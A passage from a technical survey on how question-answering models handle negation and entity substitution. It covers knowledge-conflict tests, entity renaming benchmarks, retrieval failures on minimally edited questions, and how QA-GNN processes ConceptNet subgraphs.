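Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and tested it on new questions from all six benchmarks. They compared ALiT with three other methods: fine-tuning on a replacement answer; unlikelihood training, which only penalizes the original answer; and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a replacement to the original. Variety is 100% minus the share of the most common answer, averaged over question types.

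| Training | Changed the answer, PopQA | Changed the answer, other five benchmarks | New answer was the right kind of thing, other five | Variety, other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1% | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% |
| Fine-tuning on a replacement | 96.8% | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.9% | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% |

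Unlikelihood training and DPO nearly eliminated repeats on PopQA, but on the other benchmarks only a little over half of the new answers were of the right type. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model to rely on a few stock answers. When the stock answer was also the one to avoid, the fine-tuned model changed its answer only 18.8% of the time, compared with 34.2% before training. ALiT raised that figure to 40.2%, but the model still failed to change its answer in most of these cases.

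ALiT hardly changed the model's accuracy on positive questions, and the model's average on four general tests fell only from 78.0% to 77.7%. The gains carried over to benchmarks the model hadn't trained on, including questions about images. These results support the idea that the model's response to "not" before ALiT training is usually in the right direction but too weak.

Yoon and colleagues tested ALiT on only one model and used only questions whose answers should change when negated. Their results therefore can't show whether ALiT also makes the model change answers that should stay the same when "not" is added.

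## Testing for entity substitution, and why models fail it

Changing an entity can make a model fail in more ways than adding "not" can. The model may answer from its training data instead of the passage, lack information about the new entity, or receive the wrong passage from a search system. Researchers mainly test for these failures by swapping the answer in the passage, changing the entity in the question, or renaming an entity throughout.

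### Swapping the answer in the passage

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, wrote a program that finds questions whose answer is a person, location, organization, date or number, then replaces every mention of that answer in the passage with a false one. When asked who the US fought in World War I, a model still answered "Germany" after the passage was changed to say that the US declared war on Taiwan in April 1917.

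The program can choose the replacement in four ways. In this example, the original passage says that Saint Peter guards the gates of heaven:

| Substitution | Replacement for "Saint Peter" | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Mary Quant, a person who is an answer elsewhere in the dataset | See whether the model follows the passage |
| Popularity | John Wayne, chosen by number of Wikipedia page views | See whether the new name's fame matters |
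| Type swap | The United Nations, an answer of another type | See whether the model accepts nonsense |
| Alias | Simon Peter, another name for the same person | See whether new wording alone upsets the model |

Scoring uses only the questions that the model answered correctly from the original passage. After the swap, the model can give the original answer, the substitute or something else. The memorization ratio compares the first two:

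memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

Suppose a model answered 100 questions correctly before the swap. Afterwards it gives the original answer to 20 of them, the substitute to 60 and something else to 20. The ratio leaves out the other answers, so it is 20/80, or 25%. A model that gives 5 original answers, 15 substitutes and 80 other answers also has a ratio of 25%, although it answers from the passage only 15 times. Reports of the ratio should therefore include the share of other answers.

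That share was large for Longpre and colleagues' main model, a version of Google's T5 that they fine-tuned on Natural Questions (real Google searches paired with Wikipedia passages). After a corpus substitution, T5 rarely gave the substitute more than half the time, and it gave the original answer up to 20% of the time. The team read 40 of the answers that matched neither and found that T5 had made up 19. For example, when a passage said that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", T5 answered "the oiled bird". Exact-match scoring had missed another eight that were versions of the original or the substitute, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam".

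T5 returned to the original answer mostly when that answer had appeared in its fine-tuning data. The ratio was 29.5% on the training questions and 27.1% on new questions whose answers also occurred in the training set, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not. So the model seems to have relied more on answers from fine-tuning than on knowledge from pretraining.

Larger models did this more often. On the training questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for the version with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for the one with 11 billion. T5 was also more likely to give the new answer when the substitute was a famous person rather than an obscure one, but only for answers that had occurred in training.

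Longpre and colleagues also fine-tuned T5 on passages that a search system had ranked lower and lower. As fewer of the passages contained the answer, the memorization ratio rose. This makes sense, because when the answer isn't in the passage, a model can only get the training question right by memorizing it. Training on passages that always contained the answer lowered the ratio.

They also tested a RoBERTa model that answers by selecting a span of text from the passage. It almost never gave the original answer, since the program had deleted it from the passage. But on questions it had answered correctly before the swap, it still chose something other than the substitute at least 15% of the time. Forcing a model to copy from the passage therefore keeps it from answering from memory, but doesn't make it read the passage well.

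### Altered passages and newer models

Later studies found that models followed false passages much more often. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares Longpre's results with those of a 2024 study by Xie and colleagues, in which models followed fluent false passages 96% of the time. It attributes the difference to the quality of the evidence. When a program replaces only "Germany", the date, the war and everything else in the passage still point to Germany, whereas a passage written to support a false answer has no such clues.

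The wording of the question can matter even more. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital 0.0% of the time with this prompt. The figure was 71.0% when the prompt ended "The capital of Poland is" instead of asking a question, and 95.0% when it ended "Of course, the capital of Poland is". "Of course" may suggest that the speaker wants common knowledge, but the false statement before it was the same in all three prompts. A model's memorization ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

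Replacing the one-sentence falsehood with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) made all 31 models follow the falsehood more often. Larger models generally gave the memorized answer more often, as in Longpre's experiments. Further training after pretraining had no consistent effect. On capitals, the instruction-trained versions of Mistral's Ministral-3 gave the memorized answer 41 points more often than the base versions, while the reasoning versions gave it 14 points less often.

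Size affects the results partly because small models haven't memorized the answers. The Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no memorized answer to override when they repeated the false author. A tester should therefore ask each question without a passage first and count a knowledge conflict only if the model answers correctly.

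Fouilhé and colleagues used prompts without the formatting normally used for chat models, and limited answers to ten tokens. The largest model they tested had 32 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that wording matters, but they can't show how often a leading assistant of 2026 would ignore a passage, especially if it reasons first.

Models may also keep a memorized answer when the passage would be most useful. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarizes experiments in which models were less likely to adopt the passage's answer for facts that change over time or are in dispute than for stable facts. Whether a fact was stable predicted this better than how popular it was. When a fact changes, an updated passage is most likely to be right and a memorized answer out of date.

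### When the memorized answer is the better one

It is often sensible to doubt a passage that contradicts a well-known fact, such as one saying that the US declared war on Taiwan in 1917. Doubt is even more sensible for type swaps. When the program replaced a date or number with a name, T5's memorization ratio was at least 83% on questions like those in its training data. Longpre and colleagues themselves suggest that this behavior could protect a system against deliberate misinformation.

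A model can also fail by following the passage. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites a 2025 study by Sun and colleagues that tested GPT-5.2 on tasks meant to draw on knowledge from its training. The model's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible passage contradicted that knowledge.

Fouilhé and colleagues describe situations that call for opposite behaviour. A model that has learned Argentina are the football world champions should accept a passage saying that Spain beat them in the 2026 final. But it should resist a false statement that an attacker has inserted into its input. The sentences may look alike, so the model needs information about where the text came from and what the user wants.

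Test instructions can specify whether the model should answer from the passage or give the true answer. "Answer only from the passage, even if you think it is wrong" makes "Taiwan" correct. "Answer correctly, and point out any mistakes in the passage" makes "Germany" correct. Without either instruction, the most helpful reply probably gives both answers and explains the conflict, but a scorer who accepts only "Taiwan" would mark it wrong. Asking each question under both instructions would be a better test than using either alone, because a model that always or never follows the passage would fail half of it.

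T5 had no instruction about whether to answer from the passage or from memory. Its only guidance was its fine-tuning examples, in which the passage often lacked the answer, so it had some reason not to rely on passages. Its behaviour was a fault in a system meant to answer from passages, but it is weak evidence that the model couldn't understand the altered text.

### Faithfulness-QA

Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, produced swapped passages in bulk, mainly as training data for models that should answer from retrieved documents. They started from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and TriviaQA. The program works in four steps:

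1. It builds an entity bank by running spaCy, a language-processing library, over 19,035 SQuAD passages. This gives 76,953 entities of eight types, including people, organizations and dates.
2. It matches the answer to an entity in the passage. It first looks for an identical name, then for one that contains the answer or is part of it, and finally for one that overlaps the answer's position by at least half.
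3. It picks a random entity of the same type from the bank, between 0.3 and 3 times as long as the old one, and replaces every mention. The new entity becomes the correct answer.
4. It discards faulty results, such as passages that already contained the new name or mentioned the old one more than ten times.

The program produced 99,094 altered questions from 174,640 originals. It dropped most of the others in the second step, because many answers are descriptions or common nouns that spaCy doesn't recognize as names.

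Ju and colleagues didn't train or test any model on Faithfulness-QA, so its value for training is untested. It is reasonable to expect it to help, since Longpre's T5 returned to memorized answers far less after fine-tuning on swapped passages. But every example in Faithfulness-QA rewards answering from the passage instead of from the known fact. Training on nothing else could well make a model more likely to accept false passages, as GPT-5.2 did when a plausible passage contradicted its memorized answer.

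The quality check is also limited. All 200 SQuAD examples in an automatic audit passed, meaning that the new name was present, the old one was gone, and the length was reasonable. Nobody checked whether the passages still made sense.

### Changing the entity in the question

When a question is edited to name a different entity, the passage that answered the original question usually doesn't help. *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023; a different group from the one behind NeQA) studied systems that have to find their own evidence among about 21 million Wikipedia passages. A retriever selects the passages, and a second model, the reader, uses them to answer.

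The team took original questions from the training set of Natural Questions, so the system had already been trained on them. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, generated edits, and the team kept those that changed at most three words and produced a close but different question. People then discarded unanswerable questions and supplied answers when a Google search hadn't confirmed the ones InstructGPT gave. This produced 2,293 edited questions, and another 1,050 came from AmbigQA, a dataset of vague questions rewritten to be more specific.

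Only some of the edits are entity swaps. Zhang and colleagues sorted InstructGPT's edits by part of speech, which cuts across the distinction:

| Edit | Old answer | New answer | Entity swap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pet Sematary 2" to "Pet Sematary" | Coweta County, Georgia | Maine | Yes |
| Ruler of the Holy Roman Empire in 1509 to 1519 | Maximilian I | Charles V | Yes, if dates count as entities |
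| Season 2 to season 3 of *Jersey Shore* | Miami Beach, Florida | Seaside Heights, New Jersey | Arguably |
| Who wrote the "music" to the "lyrics" of the national anthem | John Stafford Smith | Francis Scott Key | No |
| When Australia "stopped" to "started" using one-cent coins | 1992 | 1966 | No |

Date changes make up 6.6% of the edits, number changes 14.2%, and noun changes 28.0%, though the noun changes include pairs like "music" and "lyrics". The results combine all the edits, so they measure sensitivity to small changes in general. They don't cover negation, because the team threw out questions whose only new word was "not".

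The retriever was DPR, a widely used system from 2020. It uses one BERT network to turn the question into a vector and another to turn each passage into one. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results:

score(q, p) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + qₙpₙ

In an invented example with two entries per vector, the question about *Pet Sematary 2* has the vector (5, 1), the passage about that film has (5, 2), and the passage about *Pet Sematary* has (4, 4). The passages score 27 and 24, so DPR correctly returns the one about the sequel. Deleting the "2" from the question moves its vector slightly, to (5, 1.3), and the scores become 27.6 and 25.2. The passage about *Pet Sematary* gains more, but the passage about the sequel still ranks first. The question's second entry would have to exceed 2.5 to reverse the order.

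DPR's training does little to move the vectors apart. It raises the score of each question's own passage and lowers the scores of other passages, but it never compares two questions. Zhang and colleagues found that about 70% of the passages DPR returned for an edited question were the same as for the original. The drop in performance was correspondingly large:

| | Ordinary test questions | InstructGPT's edits | AmbigQA's edits |
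|---|---|---|---|
| Answer appears in the top passage | 46.6% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| Answer appears in the top 20 passages | 81.2% | 73.2% | 65.6% |
| System answers correctly from the top 20 | 49.1% | 29.3% | 21.9% |

The retriever can't be the only problem. The 20 retrieved passages contained the answer for 73.2% of InstructGPT's edits, not far below the 81.2% for ordinary questions, but the system answered only 29.3% of the edits correctly. Dividing the last row by the one above gives a rough estimate of how often the system answered correctly when the passages contained the answer. The result is 60% for ordinary questions, 40% for InstructGPT's edits and 33% for AmbigQA's. The estimate is rough because an answer can appear in a passage by chance, and the edited questions had fewer accepted answers. But the reader probably also had trouble choosing between the old evidence and the new. It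 had also been trained on the original questions, so it may have memorized the old answers, as Longpre's T5 did.

Retraining DPR to separate each question from its near-copies helped only slightly. The share of InstructGPT's edits with the answer in the top passage rose from 31.5% to 32.8%, and accuracy with 20 passages rose from 29.3% to 31.1%. Either this training was too weak, or the lack of comparison between questions causes only a small part of the problem.

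Dense retrievers, which compare vectors as DPR does, still have related weaknesses. *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers* (Yamada, Ri and colleagues, 2025) reports that these retrievers often perform poorly on questions about less common entities. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) finds that they can rank short passages, early mentions and literal word matches above passages that contain the evidence. To find out which part of a system has failed, a tester can supply the correct passage by hand and ask the edited question again. If the answer is now right, the retriever caused the error.

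### Choosing the most similar sentence

The same mistake can happen within one passage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added to SQuAD passages a sentence that resembled the question but was about something else. In one example, a model correctly identified John Elway from the passage as the quarterback who was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII. It changed its answer to Jeff Dean after they added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV."

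A program wrote the added sentences by changing names, numbers and adjectives in the question, inventing an answer of the same type, and combining the two into a statement. Crowdworkers then corrected the grammar and removed sentences that affected the right answer. Adding these sentences lowered the average F1 score of 16 models from 75.4 to 36.4. Of the wrong answers from the four models studied most closely, 96.6% came from the added sentence. In 75 of 100 failures of one model, the added sentence contained a changed entity name.

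The main test tried several sentences on each model and kept the most damaging one, which exaggerates the drop in scores. With a sentence chosen at random, the average score of the four models still fell from 75.6 to 43.4, while the human score fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. All 16 systems predate BERT, so the scores are out of date, but the explanation for the failure is still useful. A model can find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and take a name from it without checking whom the sentence is about. This error doesn't depend on memorized facts, so a test with invented people can still detect it.

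### Renaming an entity throughout

Renaming an entity everywhere in a test example changes the name in the answer but leaves the evidence the same. In *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021) did this for people, organizations and places in five datasets. Their program identifies the answer as a name, finds the part to replace (a first name, a surname, a city), picks a new name and substitutes it in the passage, question and answer key.

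This is almost the same operation as Longpre's corpus substitution, and it too can contradict known facts. But the models here could only answer by marking words in the passage, so they couldn't return the old name. Any harm from recall had to show up in some other way.

The new names came from three sources. Some were answers to other test questions, such as "Michael". Some came from lists of real names, such as "Ashvith", and some were random letters, such as "Uqlcs". BERT's exact-match scores were as follows:

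| Dataset | Original name | Name from another answer | Name from a list | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

The large drops are in SearchQA and TriviaQA, whose makers paired questions with passages automatically. A passage counted as evidence if it contained the answer, even if it was irrelevant to the question. In the other three datasets, people had marked the answers. Yan and colleagues think poor evidence encouraged models to learn which names tend to be answers, such as choosing Jack Higgins whenever a question asked for an author and the passage mentioned him. Longpre's experiment with low-ranked passages supports this, because it changed the quality of the evidence within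 the same dataset.

### Separating recalled facts from unfamiliar names

The three sources of names make it possible to divide up the drop. Replacing a name with another answer from the dataset removes what the model knows about the original person or place, but the new name is still familiar. Going on to a name from a list makes it less familiar, and random letters make it hardly recognizable as a name. The differences between successive scores on TriviaQA are:

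| Model | Loss of known facts | Less familiar name | Random letters instead of a real name | Total drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 14.4 | 8.6 | 25.0 | 48.0 |
| RoBERTa | 10.8 | 7.3 | 24.9 | 43.0 |
| SpanBERT | 10.8 | 5.2 | 11.2 | 27.2 |

Removing known facts hurt the performance of RoBERTa and SpanBERT equally, so they seem to have relied on those facts to the same extent. SpanBERT performed much better on strange names. It was trained to fill in whole stretches of hidden text instead of scattered pieces, which probably made it better at treating several pieces as one name.

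Another possible cause is the way models divide names into tokens. A common name such as "Michael" is usually a single token, while "Uqlcs" takes several, which a model has to keep together. SpanBERT uses BERT's vocabulary and so splits names in the same way, but its performance fell less than half as much as BERT's when names were replaced with random letters, so splitting can't explain all of BERT's loss. The pieces can also mislead a model by resembling parts of other names, as when Qwen2.5-7B relied on drug endings such as "-cillin" in the experiment by Mo and colleagues.

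Rare names are also harder because a model may not recognize them as names. On TriviaQA, BERT lost 36.3 points when the program replaced place names with others from a list, but 19.0 when it replaced people's names. The training set had about 12,000 place names and 54,000 names of people, so the model had less practice with places. BERT also scored 9.8 points lower on TriviaQA with names of Chinese origin than with American ones, while SpanBERT scored 3.9 lower. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that even GPT-4o, a newer model, could take the surname "Adomite" for a substance.

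Studies disagree about whether larger models handle entity substitution better. Yan and colleagues found similar drops in performance for the base and large versions of each model on TriviaQA. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, replaced names in SQuAD with African ones and found that large models did comparatively well. They also found that people's names were particularly difficult for models, while Yan and colleagues found that place names were the hardest. The two studies used different datasets and names, so neither result should count as a general rule.

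### Invented names and current models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, ran a more thorough renaming test on nine newer models. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, wrote 12 questions for each, and replaced all the names, numbers and dates with invented ones. Each article had ten invented versions. Here are five of the models:

| Model | Correct with real entities | Correct with invented entities | Failures that gave the real-world answer |
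|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7% | 92.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.7% | 90.3% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 91.8% | 88.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 76.9% | 3.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 80.9% | 75.6% | 1.0% |

The last column covers reasoning questions that the model got wrong when the answer should have changed. Models almost never fell back on the real-world answer, unlike Longpre's T5. One reason is that the invented passage doesn't mention the real people or places, so nothing in it prompts the old answer.

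The small drops in accuracy can still be large relative increases in the error rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 4.3% of the questions wrong with real entities and 7.7% with invented ones, a 78% increase. On reasoning questions whose answer changed, all nine models were significantly less accurate, by 6.5 to 8.1 points.

Recall may have helped the models with the real passages, so these drops don't prove that unfamiliar names interfere with reasoning. A model that reasons badly about the Apollo programme can still answer correctly if it has memorised the answer, but the same bad reasoning produces an error in the invented version. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answer stayed the same, a result that fits either explanation.

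In the three models Tighidet and colleagues feature, accuracy fell as the share of invented entities rose towards half, then partly recovered as the share rose further. A passage with only half its entities replaced still names real people but contains false statements about them, so the model has to handle a knowledge conflict as well as unfamiliar names. This is a good reason to replace every entity when testing reading.

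More reasoning didn't remove the gap. GPT-OSS 20B had a gap of 3.1 points at its lowest reasoning setting and 4.4 points at its highest, which was not a significant difference.

Renaming matters less on some other tasks. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) renamed the characters in 508 multiple-choice questions about mock politeness. Four models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, lost between 3.5 and 9.7 points of accuracy on average, while a model trained specially for the task lost none. These models answered without reasoning first. *STAGE* (2026) renamed characters in questions about whole screenplays and tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The estimated effects of renaming were all slightly negative, but none differed clearly from zero. The leading models of 2025 and 2026 can evidently handle most renamed texts, losing a few points where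 known names would have helped.

### Errors that spoil a swap

The studies themselves contain examples of several kinds of faulty edit:

- The new name means the same as the old one. Jia and Liang's program replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence, which should have been irrelevant, contradicted the correct answer. A related scoring mistake is to reject "the Astros" when the key says "the Houston Astros". A list of aliases helps with both.
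- The new entity is the wrong type. A label such as "number" is too broad, and Longpre's program produced a passage about "1000 sq metres farmers" in the US. Narrower types would prevent this.
- Old mentions remain. In one of the examples that Ju and colleagues print, the key has changed from the Maldives to Sri Lanka, but the passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. This could be a misprint. Their program also leaves pronouns and shortened names alone, so a passage can call a renamed woman "he".
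- The surroundings no longer fit. Another of their examples moves the actor David Soul's birthplace from Chicago to "Amritsar, Illinois". A model that doubts this has noticed a real inconsistency.
- Dates or totals become impossible. A random new birth year can fall after the person's death, and new casualty figures may not add up. Tighidet and colleagues wrote rules for each passage that keep dates in order, make parts add up to their total and prevent anyone from living to 800. This took about two hours per passage, even with Claude Opus 4.6 writing the first draft.

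Renaming can also remove information that the task requires. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a question about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. If the edit disguises the countries, nobody can answer it. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) gives a less obvious case, in which models correct damaged entries in a table of hospitals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's F1 score for repairing names and other identifying entries fell from 0.88 to 0.16 when invented syllables replaced the real names. Much of that drop may be due to missing information rather than the model, because a misspelled invented name, unlike a misspelled real one, gives almost no clue to the correct spelling.

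Faulty edits lower people's scores too. In Longpre and colleagues' check, people picked the expected answer for 91% of the original passages and 82% of those with a corpus substitution. A model that read as well as those people would also appear to lose about nine points.

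## How knowledge-graph models take in a negated or altered question

Nearly all the models tested so far answered from text and their own weights. A knowledge-augmented model also reads facts from a knowledge graph. Researchers hoped this would help with negation and entity substitution, because a graph keeps each entity and relation separate, while a transformer mixes them in the same vectors.

### Why a graph might help

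Yasunaga and colleagues illustrate the idea with a request for the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup. In logical form, the task is to find every *x* such that, for some country *c*,

Located(Europe, c) and not Held(World Cup, c) and President(c, x)

A program can exactly answer the question "Who are the presidents of European countries that have not held the World Cup?" It collects the European countries, removes those with a "Held" edge to the World Cup, and follows the "President" edges from the rest. If the only countries in the graph were France, Portugal and Ireland, the program would remove France and return the presidents of Portugal and Ireland. The program handles "not" by removing nodes, and replacing "Europe" with "Africa" changes only where the search starts.

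QA-GNN uses a graph neural network rather than a program like this. The network updates each node of a graph using messages from its neighbours, and it has to learn from examples what those messages should do. In a pilot study, Yasunaga and colleagues trained QA-GNN to answer logical queries over FB15k, a set of facts from the knowledge graph Freebase. It scored 40 on Hit@3, which measures how often a correct answer is among the top three guesses, while a language model alone scored 15.

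This result is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about negation in ordinary questions. The team reports one score for all the queries, though some contained a negation and others only required several steps. The queries were also already in logical form, which shows exactly what "not" applies to, while a model given a question in English has to work that out first.

Removing nodes also works only if the graph is complete. If nobody had recorded that France held the World Cup, the program would keep France. Gaps are common in ConceptNet, the graph that QA-GNN uses for everyday questions. In *JointLK*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2021) examined 100 errors made by a similar model and attributed 39 to missing evidence, such as the fact that lactose intolerance causes indigestion.

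### Retrieving part of ConceptNet

The English part of ConceptNet, as QA-GNN uses it, has 799,273 nodes and 2,487,810 edges. That is far too much to process for every question, so QA-GNN extracts a small subgraph for each combination of a question and an answer option. A CommonsenseQA question with five options therefore gets five subgraphs. Zhang, Bosselut and colleagues (2022), in *GREASELM*, set out the steps:

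1. Link words and phrases in the question and the option to ConceptNet nodes.
2. Add any node that lies on a path of two edges between two linked nodes.
3. Give each node a relevance score and keep the 200 highest.
4. Add every ConceptNet edge between the remaining nodes.

The linking is mostly string matching, and one phrase can match several nodes. Jun Yan's *Relational Graph Reasoning for Knowledge-Augmented Question Answering* gives the example of "apple tree", which matches "apple tree", "apple" and "tree". The program also matches different forms of a word, which can produce wrong links. For the question "What do people typically do while playing guitar?", Sun and colleagues' program links the option "singing" to both "singing" and "singe", which means to burn slightly. The nodes "burn" and "wood" then end up in the subgraph.

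On average, their program links about seven nodes from a CommonsenseQA question and two from an answer option, and the finished subgraph has about 107 nodes. The 200-node limit therefore removes nothing for many questions.

### What happens to "not" during retrieval

*KagNet*, whose linking method QA-GNN follows, filters out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"). Its error analysis lists negation as an unsolved problem because the linking step is "not sensitive to the negation words", so the model can choose the opposite of the right answer.

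Whether a cue becomes a node depends on the stop list. The code that Yasunaga and colleagues released installs NLTK, a language-processing library whose English stop list includes "no" and "not" but omits "never" and "without". If the linking step uses this list, "not" can't become a node, but "never" can if ConceptNet has a node for it. The guitar example is consistent with this list, because "typically" became a node while "what", "do" and "while" didn't.

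Even a node for "never" wouldn't help much. Its edges would lead to whatever ConceptNet relates to the word, and nothing in the graph would show which part of the question it applies to. Negative prefixes are more promising because a word like "unhappy" can match its own node. Replacing "happy" with "unhappy" can therefore change the subgraph just as an entity substitution can.

ConceptNet has some negative relations. Preprocessing merges its 42 relation types into 17, combining RelatedTo, SimilarTo and Synonym, for example, but Sun and colleagues' merged list still includes NotDesires, NotCapableOf and Antonym. These could help with a question such as "What does a child not want?" if ConceptNet has a NotDesires edge from "child" to one of the options.

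But these edges describe the world, so they don't show whether the question is negated. The same NotDesires edge would appear in the subgraph for "What does a child want?", where it counts against the option instead of for it. The model still needs the "not" from the text to determine whether the edge supports an option. The list also has no negative version of UsedFor, so ConceptNet can't directly record that a round brush is *not* used for something.

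Without information from the text, the graph may even favour the wrong option. *KagNet* suggests that short, dense connections between the concepts in a question and those in an option can make the option more plausible. But if the question asks about a brush "not used for hair", a close connection between "hair" and "hair brush" should make "hair brush" less plausible.

### QA-GNN step by step

QA-GNN joins the question and one answer option into a single text and encodes it with RoBERTa as a vector, z_LM. Plain RoBERTa uses the same kind of vector to score an option.

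**Adding a context node.** The program adds a node *z* to the subgraph to represent the whole text, with z_LM as its starting vector. It connects *z* to every node linked from the question with one type of edge, and to every node linked from the option with another. Every other node starts with a vector prepared in advance from ConceptNet's facts, so the node for "hair" starts with the same vector whether or not the question contains "not".

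**Scoring relevance.** For each node *v*, the program appends the node's name to the text and has the pretrained language model estimate how probable the name is:

ρᵥ = f_head(f_enc([text(z); text(v)]))

Here text(z) is the question and option, text(v) is the node's name, and the semicolon joins them. The encoder f_enc turns the joined text into vectors, and f_head turns those into a probability, ρᵥ, which is the relevance score. The score is meant to reduce the influence of nodes that the search picked up by accident, such as "holiday" and "river bank" in one of Yasunaga and colleagues' examples.

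**Passing messages.** The graph neural network has five layers. In each layer, every node *t* receives messages from its neighbours and itself, and updates its vector:

hₜ(new) = f_n(Σₛ αₛₜ mₛₜ) + hₜ

In this formula, hₜ is node *t*'s current vector, mₛₜ is the message from node *s* to node *t*, and αₛₜ is the attention weight that scales the message. The sum runs over *t*'s neighbours and *t* itself, and f_n is a small two-layer network. Adding the old hₜ at the end preserves the node's earlier information.

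The message depends on the sender and the kind of edge:

mₛₜ = f_m(hₛ, uₛ, rₛₜ)

The vector uₛ represents the type of node *s*, which can be the context node, a question entity, an option entity or any other node. The vector rₛₜ represents the relation between nodes *s* and *t*, such as UsedFor, together with their types. The function f_m is a linear transformation, so each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights learned in training.

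The attention weight comes from comparing two more vectors:

qₛ = f_q(hₛ, uₛ, ρₛ)

kₜ = f_k(hₜ, uₜ, ρₜ, rₛₜ)

γₛₜ = (qₛ · kₜ) / √D

αₛₜ = exp(γₛₜ) / Σⱼ exp(γₛⱼ)

The functions f_q and f_k are also linear transformations, and a small network first converts each relevance score ρ into a vector. The dot product qₛ · kₜ measures how well the two nodes match. *D* is the number of entries in each vector (200), and γₛₜ is the resulting score. The last line is a softmax over all the nodes *j* that *s* can send messages to, including itself, so the weights on a node's outgoing messages add up to 1.

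As an invented example, suppose the context node is connected only to "round brush" and "hair". If the score γ is 2 for "round brush" and 0 for both "hair" and the context node itself, the weights are 79%, 11% and 11%.

**Choosing an answer.** After the last layer, the model combines three vectors into a score for option *a*:

p(a) ∝ exp(MLP(z_LM, z_GNN, g))

Here z_LM is the original text vector, z_GNN is the updated vector of the context node, and *g* is a vector that summarizes all the other nodes. The MLP, a small network, turns the three into one number for each option. ∝ means "proportional to". A softmax over the options turns these numbers into probabilities, as in plain RoBERTa. Training adjusts the text encoder and the graph network together.

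### The path of each edit

The two edits to the brush question affect different parts of this process:

| Part of QA-GNN | "not" dropped | "hair" replaced with "art" |
|---|---|---|
| Linked nodes and retrieved subgraph | Same before pruning | "art" replaces "hair" among the question entities, and different connecting nodes come with it |
| Edges from the context node | Same | One now leads to "art" |
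| Starting vectors of the other nodes | Same | New nodes bring their own vectors |
| Starting vector of the context node | Changes if the text encoder responds to "not" | Changes if the text encoder responds to the new word |
| Relevance scores | Change if the pretrained model responds to "not" | Change, and the new nodes get scores of their own |

The "not" can therefore reach the graph only through the context node's starting vector and the relevance scores, both of which come from a language model. If these were identical with and without "not", the graph network would receive the same input for both questions, so it would give each option the same score in both cases and choose the same answer. This follows from QA-GNN's design.

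The relevance scores are probably the weaker of the two. Sun and colleagues describe this scoring as preprocessing, so it happens before fine-tuning, and training on questions can't make the scores more sensitive to "not". The scores also measure whether a node fits the topic, and "hair" is relevant to a question about a brush whether or not the brush is used for hair. Language models also tend to repeat recent words, which would keep the score of "hair" high.

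The text encoder may retain some of the negation. If RoBERTa responds too weakly to "not", like the larger models that Zhou's and Yoon's teams studied, a graph network could amplify the small difference in the context node's vector. For example, a small change in attention in the first layer could affect which facts influence later layers. Training the encoder and graph network together could also make the encoder respond more strongly. But the model would have to learn either behavior from training questions whose answers depend on negation, and these are scarce.

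Entity substitution is easier to handle than negation because a new entity gives the graph network a different subgraph, with new facts, even if the text vector hardly changes. The model still needs the text to interpret those facts. In the question about a brush "not used for art", the node "art" is probably closely connected to "art supply", and only the word "not" shows that this connection counts against "art supply".

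The graph's advantage also disappears for some entity edits:

- **Exchanging two entities.** "What would a cat do to a mouse?" and "What would a mouse do to a cat?" link to the same nodes. With the same options, they retrieve the same subgraph apart from any effect of pruning, so the model depends on the text encoder to distinguish them, as it does with "not".
- **Using an invented name.** A name such as "Uqlcs" has no node. Everyday questions nearly always contain something that ConceptNet covers, and *KagNet* found more than one linked concept for over 98% of combinations of question and option. Coverage is poorer in medicine. For 5% of the examples in MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, Zhang and colleagues retrieved no entities from a graph of 9,958 medical nodes. Their model then falls back on the text alone.

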